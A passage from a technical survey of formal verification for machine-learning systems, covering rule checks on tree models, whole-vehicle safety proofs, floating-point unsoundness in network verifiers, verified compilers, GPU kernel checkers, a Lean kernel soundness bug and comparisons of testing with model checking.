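### An accurate model that breaks physical rules

When experts know rules that any good predictor should obey, verification can reveal faults that an accuracy score does not show. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, for instance towards a riverbank. The models learned from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using groundwater depth, distance to the nearest bank or other open face, slope, and strength of shaking.

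These models are not neural networks but collections of decision trees. Each tree asks questions such as "is the groundwater deeper than 3 metres?" and ends in a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. Because every question compares one measurement with a threshold, the trees divide the possible inputs into finitely many boxes with a constant output in each. An SMT solver can therefore always decide whether a rule holds, given enough time. Kumar wrote four rules:

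- If the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, the model doesn't predict sliding.
- Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk when the other measurements stay the same.
- If the site is more than 2.5 kilometres from an open face and the shaking is below 0.35 g, the model doesn't predict sliding.
- The third rule holds at least where the ground is practically flat.

A model with 82.5% accuracy broke all four rules. Test examples were unlikely to expose this, because only four of the 7,291 sites meet the conditions of the third rule and only one meets those of the fourth. A model can be wrong on every input such a rule covers with almost no effect on its accuracy. SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each measurement contributed to a prediction, was also not a reliable substitute for verification. In some counterexamples, it could rank the measurement responsible for the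 violation last of the four.

Kumar retrained one of the models so that stronger shaking could only raise the predicted risk. It then satisfied the second rule but still violated rules that involve several measurements, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. A model of another type, with similar restrictions on all four measurements, satisfied three rules and narrowly violated the groundwater rule, with 67.2% accuracy. Always answering "no sliding" would be 58% accurate. None of the 33 models in the study both exceeded 80% accuracy and satisfied every rule.

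The drop is surprisingly large if the rules are true, since obeying a true rule shouldn't make a model much worse. One possible explanation is that the four measurements include no direct measure of the soil, and the model partly used the strength of shaking as a proxy for it. The rules could also be too strict in places. Kumar describes the thresholds as engineering limits for this site, not universal laws. A counterexample shows that a model violates a rule, and an expert still has to decide which to change.

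### From the network to the whole vehicle

A proof about a network's output is useful mainly as one step in a proof about the machine it controls. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide such a proof in two. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W a description of the physical world, and Φ the safety property of the whole. The engineer looks for a property ψ of the network alone such that

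ψ(N), and for every function f: if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f))).

A neural-network verifier proves the first part, and an engineer proves the second in a proof assistant without looking inside the network.

Their main example is a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the car's sideways position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind. The wind changes by at most 1 from one step to the next, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the latest reading x₀ and the previous one x₁, and its output is added to the velocity. The property ψ is that, whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

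|N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

In other words, the network's output stays within 1.25 of the simple formula x₁ − 2x₀. Call the difference r, and let e₀ and e₁ be the errors in the two readings. Substituting the formula into the equations of motion makes the old position, velocity and wind cancel, which leaves

next position = change in wind − 2e₀ + e₁ + r.

The right-hand side is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3. So the car is less than 3 units from the middle of the road, the next reading is below 3.25, and ψ applies again at the following step. By induction, a car that starts at rest in the middle with no wind never goes more than 3 units from the middle, however long it drives. Automatic tools that analyse the network and vehicle together usually cover only a limited time.

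The proof also depends on the sensor's accuracy. If the sensor's error could reach 0.3, the sum would be 3.15 and the proof would fail, even with the same network.

When a proof is split, its two halves may use different versions of ψ. To prevent this, Daggitt and colleagues have the engineer write ψ once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for the verifier and for any of four proof assistants. They proved the car safe in all four, and used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device whose state changes continuously. The verifier is part of the trusted base unless it produces a proof that another program can check.

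The robot's builders already have the second half of such an argument. If the network keeps to 0.5 metres per second whenever d < 3, the robot meets its requirement for obstacles within 2 metres, as long as d is never more than 1 metre too high. The first half is missing because the hand-checked network doesn't meet that condition. The engineer proved the limit only for d up to 2, which would be enough only if the sensor never overestimated distance. If a person is 1.5 metres away and the sensor reports 2.5, which is within its allowed error, the network outputs 0.55 metres per second and the robot breaks its requirement.

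Retraining might produce a network such as

v = 0.4 · max(0, d) − 0.4 · max(0, d − 1) + 0.5 · max(0, d − 3),

which orders 0.4 metres per second everywhere from 1 to 3 metres. Alternatively, the decision program could cap the speed at 0.5 whenever d < 3. The cap is easier to prove and keeps working after any later retraining.

Neither repair helps if the sensor's error exceeds 1 metre. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows how a proof can use a perception system that is reliable only some of the time. Its example is an automatic emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a trained network, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three distances.

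When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because the median of three numbers lies between any two of them. Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away, the radar reports 19.5 and the laser 20.3. The median is then 20.3 if the camera reports 80 metres and 19.5 if it reports 0. Vin and colleagues can therefore prove this case in Lean without assuming anything about the camera's network, and use all their simulated tests for the remaining conditions.

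This gives a stronger guarantee from the same number of tests. Suppose the guarantees cover 80% of driving, and 3,000 simulated drives pass without a failure. If the drives sample all conditions, they support a failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If they sample only the other 20%, the same bound applies within that 20%, so the overall failure rate is below about 0.02%. In both of their case studies, the emergency brake and a drone, Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system with the same effort.

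The result depends on the manufacturers' guarantees, which the proof assumes are true, and on how often rain, snow and narrow vehicles really occur. It also requires simulated snow to affect the sensors as real snow does. The warehouse robot has only one distance sensor, so the whole proof depends on the assumption that the sensor's error stays below a metre.

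## From the checked version to the program that runs

The proofs about the robot's speed network treat distances, weights and speeds as exact real numbers. The robot's processor rounds those numbers, may add them in a different order, and follows instructions that a compiler produced. Any of these can make the running program differ from the version the proofs cover.

### Rounding and the order of addition

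Just above 2^24 (16,777,216), 32-bit numbers can represent only even whole numbers, as BF16 does above 256, so 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. A computer that works from left to right therefore gets

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0.

If it does the subtraction first, it gets

2^24 − 2^24 + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic both answers are 1. With 64-bit numbers the same thing happens at 2^53.

Parallel hardware often changes the order of additions. To add a thousand products of inputs and weights, a GPU gives each thread a share and then combines the partial sums. The size of the shares can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. Some programs add each partial sum to the total as soon as its thread finishes, so the order can differ between two runs on the same input.

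In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) turned floating-point errors into a systematic attack on image classifiers checked with MIPVerify, a verifier that is sound and complete in theory. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not affect the answer, then searched among those changes. For several of PyTorch's methods for computing a layer, they found images that the running program misclassified despite the proof. They had to search separately for each method because each rounds differently.

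That attack depends on a proof with almost no margin. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a more general problem. It calls a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always hold for the exact network, and *practically sound* if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. Careful verifiers already round their bounds outwards, which is enough for theoretical soundness but not for practical soundness. Suppose a verifier computes 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 from left to right. It does so without rounding and proves that the result is exactly 1, but a machine that computes 2^24 + 1 first rounds it to 2^24 and outputs 0. A verifier that followed the machine's order would round 2^24 + 1 outwards to [2^24, 2^24 + 2] and finish with [0, 2], which contains both answers.

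No simple rule guarantees a safe order. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers by size is not always enough, and they suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is intractable in general.

To test real verifiers, they modified a network that recognises handwritten digits so that it worked normally in some computing environments and failed in others, depending on the precision of the numbers or the order of the additions. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when a GPU processed them ten at a time, but 0.11% when the same GPU processed them one at a time. They tried eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, which is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. All eight detected the most easily triggered fault that depended on the order of additions, and four detected one that was harder to trigger. None detected the hardest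 one or the fault that depended on precision, so none was practically sound.

The hardest fault did not appear in any environment the team tried, so missing it has had no practical effect yet. The precision fault did appear, and verifiers that calculated with 64-bit numbers missed a network that failed at 32 bits. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, so the result matters most to a company that accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because a verifier has passed it. For the robot's builders, rounding is mainly a problem when a proof holds with no margin, as theirs did at 2 metres.

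### Making the proof cover the real arithmetic

The cheapest remedy is an explicit error margin. If a computer adds n numbers in any order, without overflow, the total differs from the exact sum by at most

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error in one rounding, 2^-24 for 32-bit numbers. Suppose the last layer of the speed network adds 100 numbers whose absolute values total at most 10. The error is then at most 99 × 10 / 2^24, or about 0.00006. If a verifier proves that the exact speed is at most 0.4999 metres per second, the computed speed stays below 0.5 in every order, provided that errors from earlier layers contribute less than the remaining 0.00004.

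The retrained network that outputs 0.4 metres per second has plenty of room for this margin, but the margin grows quickly at lower precision. In BF16, u is 2^-8, and the error bound for the same sum is almost 4 metres per second, more than twice the robot's top speed. The actual error would usually be far smaller, but a bound that large would be useless.

*Fixed-point arithmetic* avoids the problem of order by storing each number as a whole multiple of a small unit, such as 0.001, and adding the multiples as integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so every order gives the same result. Jia and Rinard mention this approach, as do Szász and colleagues. However, rounding the weights to multiples of 0.001 produces a slightly different network, so engineers have to verify the rounded network and measure its accuracy again. They also have to show that no total overflows.

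Engineers can instead fix the order of operations and have the verifier follow it exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then practically sound for the sums they study. But the processor may run more slowly because it can't combine partial sums as they arrive. A new chip, library or batch size can also invalidate the proof.

The most exact option is to verify the deployed arithmetic bit by bit, as CBMC does for C code. This needs no margin, but the NeuroCodeBench results showed that it is hard even for small networks.

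A simpler solution for the robot's builders is to have the decision program cap the speed at 0.5 whenever d < 3. The last step is then a comparison with 0.5, which the processor can store exactly. The limit holds whatever the network computes, unless the result is "not a number", which the program should treat as a command to stop.

### Carrying a proof through the compiler

A proof about source code applies to the machine code only if the compiler preserves the properties that were proved. One solution is to prove that the compiler does so. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, used Rocq to prove that its output refines its input, which means the compiled program does only what the C program allows. Their proof covers every C program without undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array. A sound static analyser can show that the robot's code has no undefined behaviour, and onnx2c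 can turn the speed network into C for CompCert to compile.

CompCert's proof covers most, but not all, of the compiler. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes recalls that researchers who tested CompCert with random programs found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimisations. The main drawback of a verified compiler is that each new optimisation needs its own proof.

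*Translation validation* checks each compilation separately. An ordinary compiler translates the code, and a second program then tries to prove that the output refines the input. The seL4 team used the method to extend its proof from the kernel's C code to the machine code that GCC produced.

Axon, a compiler written in Lean, combines the two approaches. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote the compiler and its proofs in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. Lean proofs cover the basic translation for every program. The optimisations have no such proofs, but each must produce a *certificate*, a record of why its result is equivalent to the original. Suppose a loop computes 4 × i in every round, and an optimisation replaces the multiplication with a variable t that grows by 4 each round. The certificate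 would state that t = 4i at that point in the program. A checker, itself proved correct, confirms that this is true at the start and that each round preserves it, since t + 4 = 4(i + 1). If the check fails, Axon discards the optimisation and keeps the slower but correct code. Claude could therefore add a new optimisation within minutes without proving it correct.

Testing exposed one Axon bug that the proofs could easily have missed. Compiled programs kept values in register x18, which macOS reserves on ARM processors. Axon's formal machine model describes the processor, which lets any program use x18.

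The formal model can also describe the processor incorrectly. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes running random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions both in the model and on a real machine, and comparing the results. Across this and other random tests of Axon, most inputs at first exposed a defect or a rejected certificate. After a coding agent made a few repairs, new random inputs exposed neither problem. A rejected certificate only reduces speed, but a wrong description of an instruction is more serious because every proof about the compiled code relies on it.

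Engineers can also prove properties of the machine code directly, so that they don't have to trust the compiler. But machine code lacks the named variables and loops that make a program understandable, and recompiling the program may require a new proof. This extra work matters less now that language models, including Claude, can write such proofs.

Verification of compilers that turn neural networks into code for GPUs and TPUs mostly covers individual steps. *TensorRight* (2025) describes a tool that automatically proves correct the rules such a compiler uses to replace one group of tensor operations with another. Gaonkar, He and Li (2026), in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, check a later step, in which the compiler replaces part of a program with a single large operation built into the chip. Their prototype verified several such replacements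 on two open-source chips. The method needs a formal description of the hardware, which outside researchers are less likely to have for a proprietary chip.

Google relies heavily on testing for XLA, the compiler that Anthropic blamed for Claude's missing tokens. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) report that XLA's test suite has more than 40,000 hand-written unit tests, which expand to nearly 200,000 cases and over a million runs. Compiler bugs that silently change results still get through, because the suite can't cover every combination of operations, array sizes and memory layouts. Google already compiles the same operation in many ways to find the fastest, so the team began comparing the outputs of these versions as well. It also has AI agents write new tests and draft repairs. These methods have led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs, and another 103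 findings are under review.

### Checking GPU kernels

GPU kernels are small programs that each carry out a single operation, and programmers write many of them by hand for speed. Most are short enough to verify one at a time. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) compares a kernel with a simpler reference version by running both on symbols instead of numbers, so that each output becomes a formula. An algebra program then tries to reduce the difference between the two formulas to zero. If it can't, Racer looks for exact numbers that make them differ, and then uses an SMT solver.

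One bug Racer found was in code that normalises images. An earlier step stores r = 1/√(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover the variance, the kernel should compute 1/r² − ε, but it computed 1/r² + ε. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the result is 1.00002 instead of 1. A test has to tolerate differences of this size because correct kernels also have rounding errors. The formulas have no rounding, so any difference between them is a real error.

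Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 code collections:

| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent in at least one configuration, with no sign of a bug | 1,698 |
| Possible bug | 197 |
| Ran out of time | 14 |
| Used features that Racer can't handle | 499 |

They traced the possible bugs to 82 distinct faults, 76 of them new, and 41 of the new ones have since been confirmed, mostly by the developers. By their assessment, even testing every possible tensor would have exposed only 47 of the 82. The others depended on factors like leftover values in memory, the timing of threads, or writes outside the output array, which tests don't check. But each proof applies to only one set of array sizes and launch settings, so a kernel that Racer proved equivalent could still fail at another size.

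Timing faults are the hardest to reproduce. On recent Nvidia GPUs, one group of threads loads data while another starts multiplications, which run in the background. Suppose the last part of a kernel copies the result to memory without waiting for the multiplication to finish. The result is still correct whenever the multiplication happens to finish first, which could be every time during testing.

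*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) checks for this fault without trying every possible timing. The tool first proves that the kernel's signals and waits impose the same order in every run, and uses that order to build a graph of which operations must come before others. It then looks for a pair of operations that the graph leaves unordered and that use the same memory, with at least one writing to it. If there is no such pair, every read returns the same value in every run, so the tool can derive a single formula for each output and compare it with the reference.

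Of 189 kernel configurations, SentryWard verified 105, in a median time of 14.9 seconds, and flagged possible faults in 64. Its findings led to repairs in four widely used libraries, including vLLM. The same analysis can identify waits that a kernel doesn't need. In 95 kernels, Wu and colleagues removed 37.7% of the synchronisation steps, which made some kernels up to 15% faster. Programmers therefore have a reason to verify kernels even if they are confident that the code is correct.

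Other tools cover less. Volta, which Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, was the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It found 9 of the 82 bugs that Racer found, though this comparison favours Racer because it leaves out any bugs Racer missed. *ProofWright* (2025) uses language models to write the proofs. It proved 74% of a set of AI-written kernels free of memory errors and timing faults, taking about three minutes for each, but it could prove that a kernel computed the right function only for some of the kernels that process each array element separately. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) points out that these proofs of correct function depend on a language model's unverified translation of the kernel into Rocq.

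Racer and SentryWard both analyse PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that Nvidia documents. An Nvidia program then translates PTX into the chip's own instructions, and neither tool checks that step. Both tools also model arithmetic as exact, using real numbers, so engineers still need a separate margin for rounding error.

### What a proof takes on trust

Suppose the robot's builders have a proof that the speed stays within its limit near obstacles. A typical trusted base for that proof would include:

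| Trusted part | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Specification | One engineer means metres and another millimetres. |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | The sensor is wrong by more than a metre. |
| Network verifier | A bug makes it report a proof that it doesn't have. |
| Proof assistant's checking program | It accepts an invalid step. |
| File conversion | The robot's weights differ from those the verifier read. |
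| Arithmetic | Rounding takes the speed over the limit. |
| Compiler, libraries and runtime | The machine code differs from the source. |
| Unverified code nearby | The program that reads messages crashes on a malformed one. |
| Hardware | A memory fault changes a weight. |

Verification can shrink this list, though the specification always stays on it. A verified compiler, for example, replaces trust in the whole compiler with trust in its proof and in a formal model of the processor.

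AI agents wrote a file-compression program called lean-zip in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The blogger kirancodes then had Claude attack it with 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the application code, but it found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the code that reads archive files, which crashed when the size recorded in a file was impossibly large. The other was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but a 64-bit number can't exceed 2^64 − 1. For n = 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the program reserved 23 bytes and could then write far more.

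### The bug in Lean's own checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI help, that appeared to refute the famous Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof (unrelated to GPU kernels).

De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When a definition nested one data type inside another in a particular way, the kernel did not check some of the arguments. An ill-formed argument there made it possible to prove a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including that the robot never exceeds its speed limit. Lean's front end rejects such arguments before they reach the kernel, so people who wrote proofs in the normal way were safe. An attacker needed a program that sent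 the definition directly to the kernel. But the exploit also worked against comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest (Lean, 2026). The developers published a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example.

One defence is to check each proof again with a separately written program, so that a false proof is accepted only if both programs have bugs that let it through. Kumar's proof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. The nanoda bug it exploited was unrelated to the kernel's, and nanoda's developers had just fixed it. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

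In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), the creator of Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI security model had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had relied on a false proof in those cases, but they show that a second checker can catch errors that the first one misses.

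A stronger defence is to verify the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker added to Lean in October with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, and con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To guard against errors there, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation refines the original algorithm, so a compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed.

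Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds, fast enough for everyday use. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

For a team that isn't under attack, a wrong theorem is a much more likely problem than a wrong checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 290 of which came with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume it did.

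### Certificates for network verifiers

Neural-network verifiers are large programs that change often, and the competition organisers have rejected many of their answers. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check unless the verifier also outputs a certificate.

The hand-checked speed network shows what a certificate can look like. The claim is that v is at most 0.5 for every d from 0 to 2, so a counterexample would need v > 0.5. The certificate splits the range at d = 1 and gives one multiplier for each half:

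- If d ≤ 1, then v = 0.4d. Multiplying d ≤ 1 by 0.4 gives v ≤ 0.4, which contradicts v > 0.5.
- If d ≥ 1, then v = 0.1d + 0.3. Multiplying d ≤ 2 by 0.1 and adding 0.3 gives v ≤ 0.5, which is again a contradiction.

A verifier may need a long search to find the split and the multipliers, but a checker needs only a few multiplications and additions to confirm them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Each case of a ReLU network is a set of linear inequalities, so certificates of this kind are always possible in principle.

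Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce these certificates. Researchers wrote a checker for them in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved properties of the checker in the same system. The checker calculates with exact fractions, so rounding can't make it accept a bad certificate. With such a checker, the verifier no longer has to be in the trusted base, because a bug in the verifier can at worst produce a certificate that the checker rejects.

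The main drawback is the size of the certificate, which needs an entry for every case the verifier examined, and a hard problem can have millions. The method also relies on dividing the network into linear pieces, which is impossible for attention. A valid certificate applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so the robot's builders would still have to allow for rounding.

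## How the results compare with testing

To compare testing with a formal method fairly, researchers have to apply both to the same system, with the same requirements and comparable effort. They also have to count the bugs each method found, the bugs it missed and the properties it proved. In the seL4 project, verification found ten times as many bugs in the C code as testing did, but the comparison doesn't meet this standard because the team put far less effort into testing.

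Missed bugs are the hardest to count, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real system. Researchers can plant bugs, although these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They can also pool the bugs that each method found, but this leaves out any bug that every method missed. Proofs need a separate count, because otherwise a tester who finds no violation and a model checker that proves there is none would both score zero.

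### Control models for aircraft

*Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to this standard. The team used 11 control models written in Simulink, an engineering language whose diagrams can be run as simulations. The models came with 92 requirements from an unnamed aerospace and defence company. Ten of the 11 correspond to challenge problems that Lockheed Martin has released. The company had planted faults typical of its experience without telling the team where they were. Each method had users who knew it well, because some of the team had developed the testing method and two worked for the maker of the model checker, QVTrace.

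The testing method doesn't pick inputs blindly. It gives each run a score for how close it came to violating the requirement. For the robot's requirement that v ≤ 0.5 whenever D < 2, the score is

the lowest value, over the whole run, of max(D − 2, 0.5 − v).

If the robot passes a person at 1.5 metres while moving at 0.3 metres per second, the value at that moment is 0.2. At 0.45 metres per second it is 0.05, and at 0.6 it is −0.1, which is a violation. The program changes the inputs slightly, runs the simulation again, and keeps the change if the score falls. Each search repeated this 150 times. Because the changes are random, Nejati and colleagues ran 30 searches for every requirement.

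Testing found that 40 of the 92 requirements were violated. QVTrace found 23 of the same violations and no others, but it also proved that 41 requirements held. Neither method settled the remaining 11. When QVTrace produced a result, it was much faster than testing, averaging 0.6 seconds for a proof and 2.2 seconds for a violation. A single test search took 5.8 minutes on average, so 30 searches took nearly three hours of computing. But QVTrace could also run for a long time without producing a result, in one case for 2.6 hours.

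Five of the 17 violations that QVTrace missed were in an aircraft autopilot, which it couldn't translate into logic because the model includes the continuous motion of the aircraft and the wind. The other 12 were of requirements that QVTrace could check for only a limited number of steps, or for none. In a model of two connected water tanks, for example, it could search at most 260 steps ahead, but violations appeared at around 500 and 1,000 steps. When the team made the tanks smaller and moved their sensors closer together, the violations appeared sooner and QVTrace found all of them.

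The totals don't show that QVTrace did much better than testing on one model, a state machine that switches an aircraft to autopilot if the pilot is not in control. QVTrace settled all 13 of the model's requirements, proving seven and finding violations of six, in under a second each on average. Testing found the same six violations, but in only 33 of 180 searches, and it found two of them in only one search out of 30 each. This is probably because a true-or-false signal gives the same score however close a run is to failing, so the score can't guide the search. With a single search per requirement, testing would have found about 32 of the 40 violations across all models on average, but only about one of the six in the state machine.

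The robot's decision program is also a state machine, so this result supports using a model checker for it. The robot's braking is more like the autopilot.

Neither model checking nor testing settled whether a small neural network with two inputs met its two requirements. QVTrace, a model checker, stopped without an answer after 33 minutes on one requirement and 14 minutes on the other, and testing found no violation of either. General-purpose model checkers were a poor choice for neural networks in 2019, and the specialised verifiers in the 2026 competition handle much larger networks.

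### Thousands of C programs

Beyer and Lemberger (2017), in *Software Verification: Testing vs. Model Checking*, reached nearly the opposite result. They ran six test generators and four model checkers on 5,693 C programs, 1,490 of which contained a known fault. Each tool had up to 15 minutes per program. A test generator got credit for a fault only if one of its inputs made the running program reach that fault.

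The best test generator, Klee, found 826 of the faults, and all six together found 887. The best model checker, a version of ESBMC, found 949, and all four together found 1,092. The test generators found 84 faults that every model checker missed.

Much of the gap comes from one group of programs. The test generators found none of the faults in 307 programs taken from Linux device drivers, while the model checkers found 147. On the remaining 1,183 faulty programs, the model checkers found 945 faults and the test generators found 887. The test generators did better on programs that work with arrays, finding 31 faults to the model checkers' 13. The programs in the comparison also come from the collection used in the annual competition for software verifiers, so the model checkers' developers had been improving their tools on programs like these for years.

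The two kinds of tool also overlap more than the totals show. Klee runs a program on symbols, collects the conditions along each path and uses an SMT solver to find an input that satisfies them. It is a test generator because it outputs test inputs, but it finds them by formal reasoning. The fuzzer AFL, which mutates inputs and keeps those that reach new code, found 605 faults. A tool that generated purely random inputs found 292.

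The two studies may differ because some faults require a rare input and others require a long run. Suppose a program fails only when a 32-bit input equals 48,213. A random test hits that value about once in 4.3 billion attempts, while a solver finds it immediately. In the water tanks, almost any run exposes the fault if it goes on long enough. Running 1,000 steps takes little computing time, but the formula for 1,000 steps may be too large to solve. An engineer who knows which kind of fault is more likely can choose the method that suits it. Otherwise, Nejati and colleagues suggest trying the model checker first, because it usually succeeds within seconds if it succeeds at all.

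### A robot that hands objects to people

Neither study involved a physical machine. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, examined a robot called BERT2 as it handed an object to a human co-worker, the most critical step in a manufacturing task. They used three methods:

- **Model checking.** The team built a formal model of the robot and the person by hand, with clocks and probabilities, and checked it with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.
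- **Simulation.** They ran the robot's real code with a simulated person, while automatic monitors watched for violations.
- **Experiment.** They tested the real robot with people in a laboratory.

Model checking covers every run of the formal model, but the model leaves out most of the physical detail. A simulation includes the arm's movement but covers only a sample of runs. Experiments are the most realistic, but time, cost and safety limit them to far fewer runs. Each requirement also existed in three versions: a logical formula, a check in program code, and English text.

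The team's methods gave conflicting results for the same requirements. A conflict alone doesn't show which result is wrong. Suppose a model checker proves that the warehouse robot always slows within two steps of an obstacle appearing, but the robot takes three in a simulated run. The formal model may leave out dropped messages, in which case the proof missed a real fault. The simulator may deliver messages later than the real sensor does. Or the formula may count steps from when the message arrives, while the monitor counts from when the obstacle appears.

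Webster and colleagues investigated each disagreement, corrected the formal model, the simulator or the wording of the requirement, and repeated the checks until the three methods agreed. Comparing the methods exposes mistakes that a single method would miss, including mistakes in translating a requirement. But each correction makes the results less independent. If engineers adjust a simulator until it matches a proof, its agreement with the proof is weak evidence. The experiments partly avoid this problem, because nobody can adjust how a real arm moves.

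The study doesn't rank the methods by how many bugs they found. Such a ranking would mean little because, for example, a model checker can't detect that an object slips out of the gripper if the formal model doesn't include friction.

### Turning random tests into proofs

The usual way to look for security holes in C libraries is fuzzing, which means running the code on enormous numbers of partly random inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source software. Programmers supply *entry points*, small functions that pass the fuzzer's bytes to the library.

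Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem that turned these tests into theorems. If P is the compiled program for one entry point, the theorem has the form

for every input b shorter than 64 MB: P, run on b, exits normally.

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them with its kernel. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and that the work took a few weeks.

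The theorem covers every possible input below 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer would try practically none of them even if it ran for years. Most of the specification came from the existing tests, in which programmers had already decided which functions to call and what counted as a failure. This avoids much of the risk that a language model writes a requirement with the wrong meaning.

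The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian-language news site OpenNET, reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. No person could read proofs this long, but people have to read only the theorems and the description of the machine.

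A proof attempt fails where the program can crash, so the project also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, allowed a malicious file to cause a write past the end of a buffer. Anthropic reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

The results are strong evidence that fuzzing leaves many bugs behind, but weaker evidence that proof was needed to find them, because Claude had to study the code closely to write the proofs, and language models can find many bugs just by reading code. A fair comparison would give the same model the same amount of computing and ask it only to look for bugs. Unlike a proof, that search could not guarantee that no bugs of the kind covered remain.

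The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the code that these entry points reach, and in some cases only after Claude had repaired it.
- It applies to a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. Most servers use other processors, so they run different machine code, which a compiler could have translated wrongly.
- It assumes a single thread and a program that contains all the library code it needs. Faults in timing, in separately loaded libraries or in the hardware are outside it.
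- Claude could not prove some targets. Anthropic is publishing their specifications, so that others can try.

A program can also finish without crashing but give the wrong answer, like the robot's training code that always divided by 64. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A fuzzer that watches for crashes and a proof that a program never crashes would both miss most of them, unless an assertion happens to check the rule. The researchers tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

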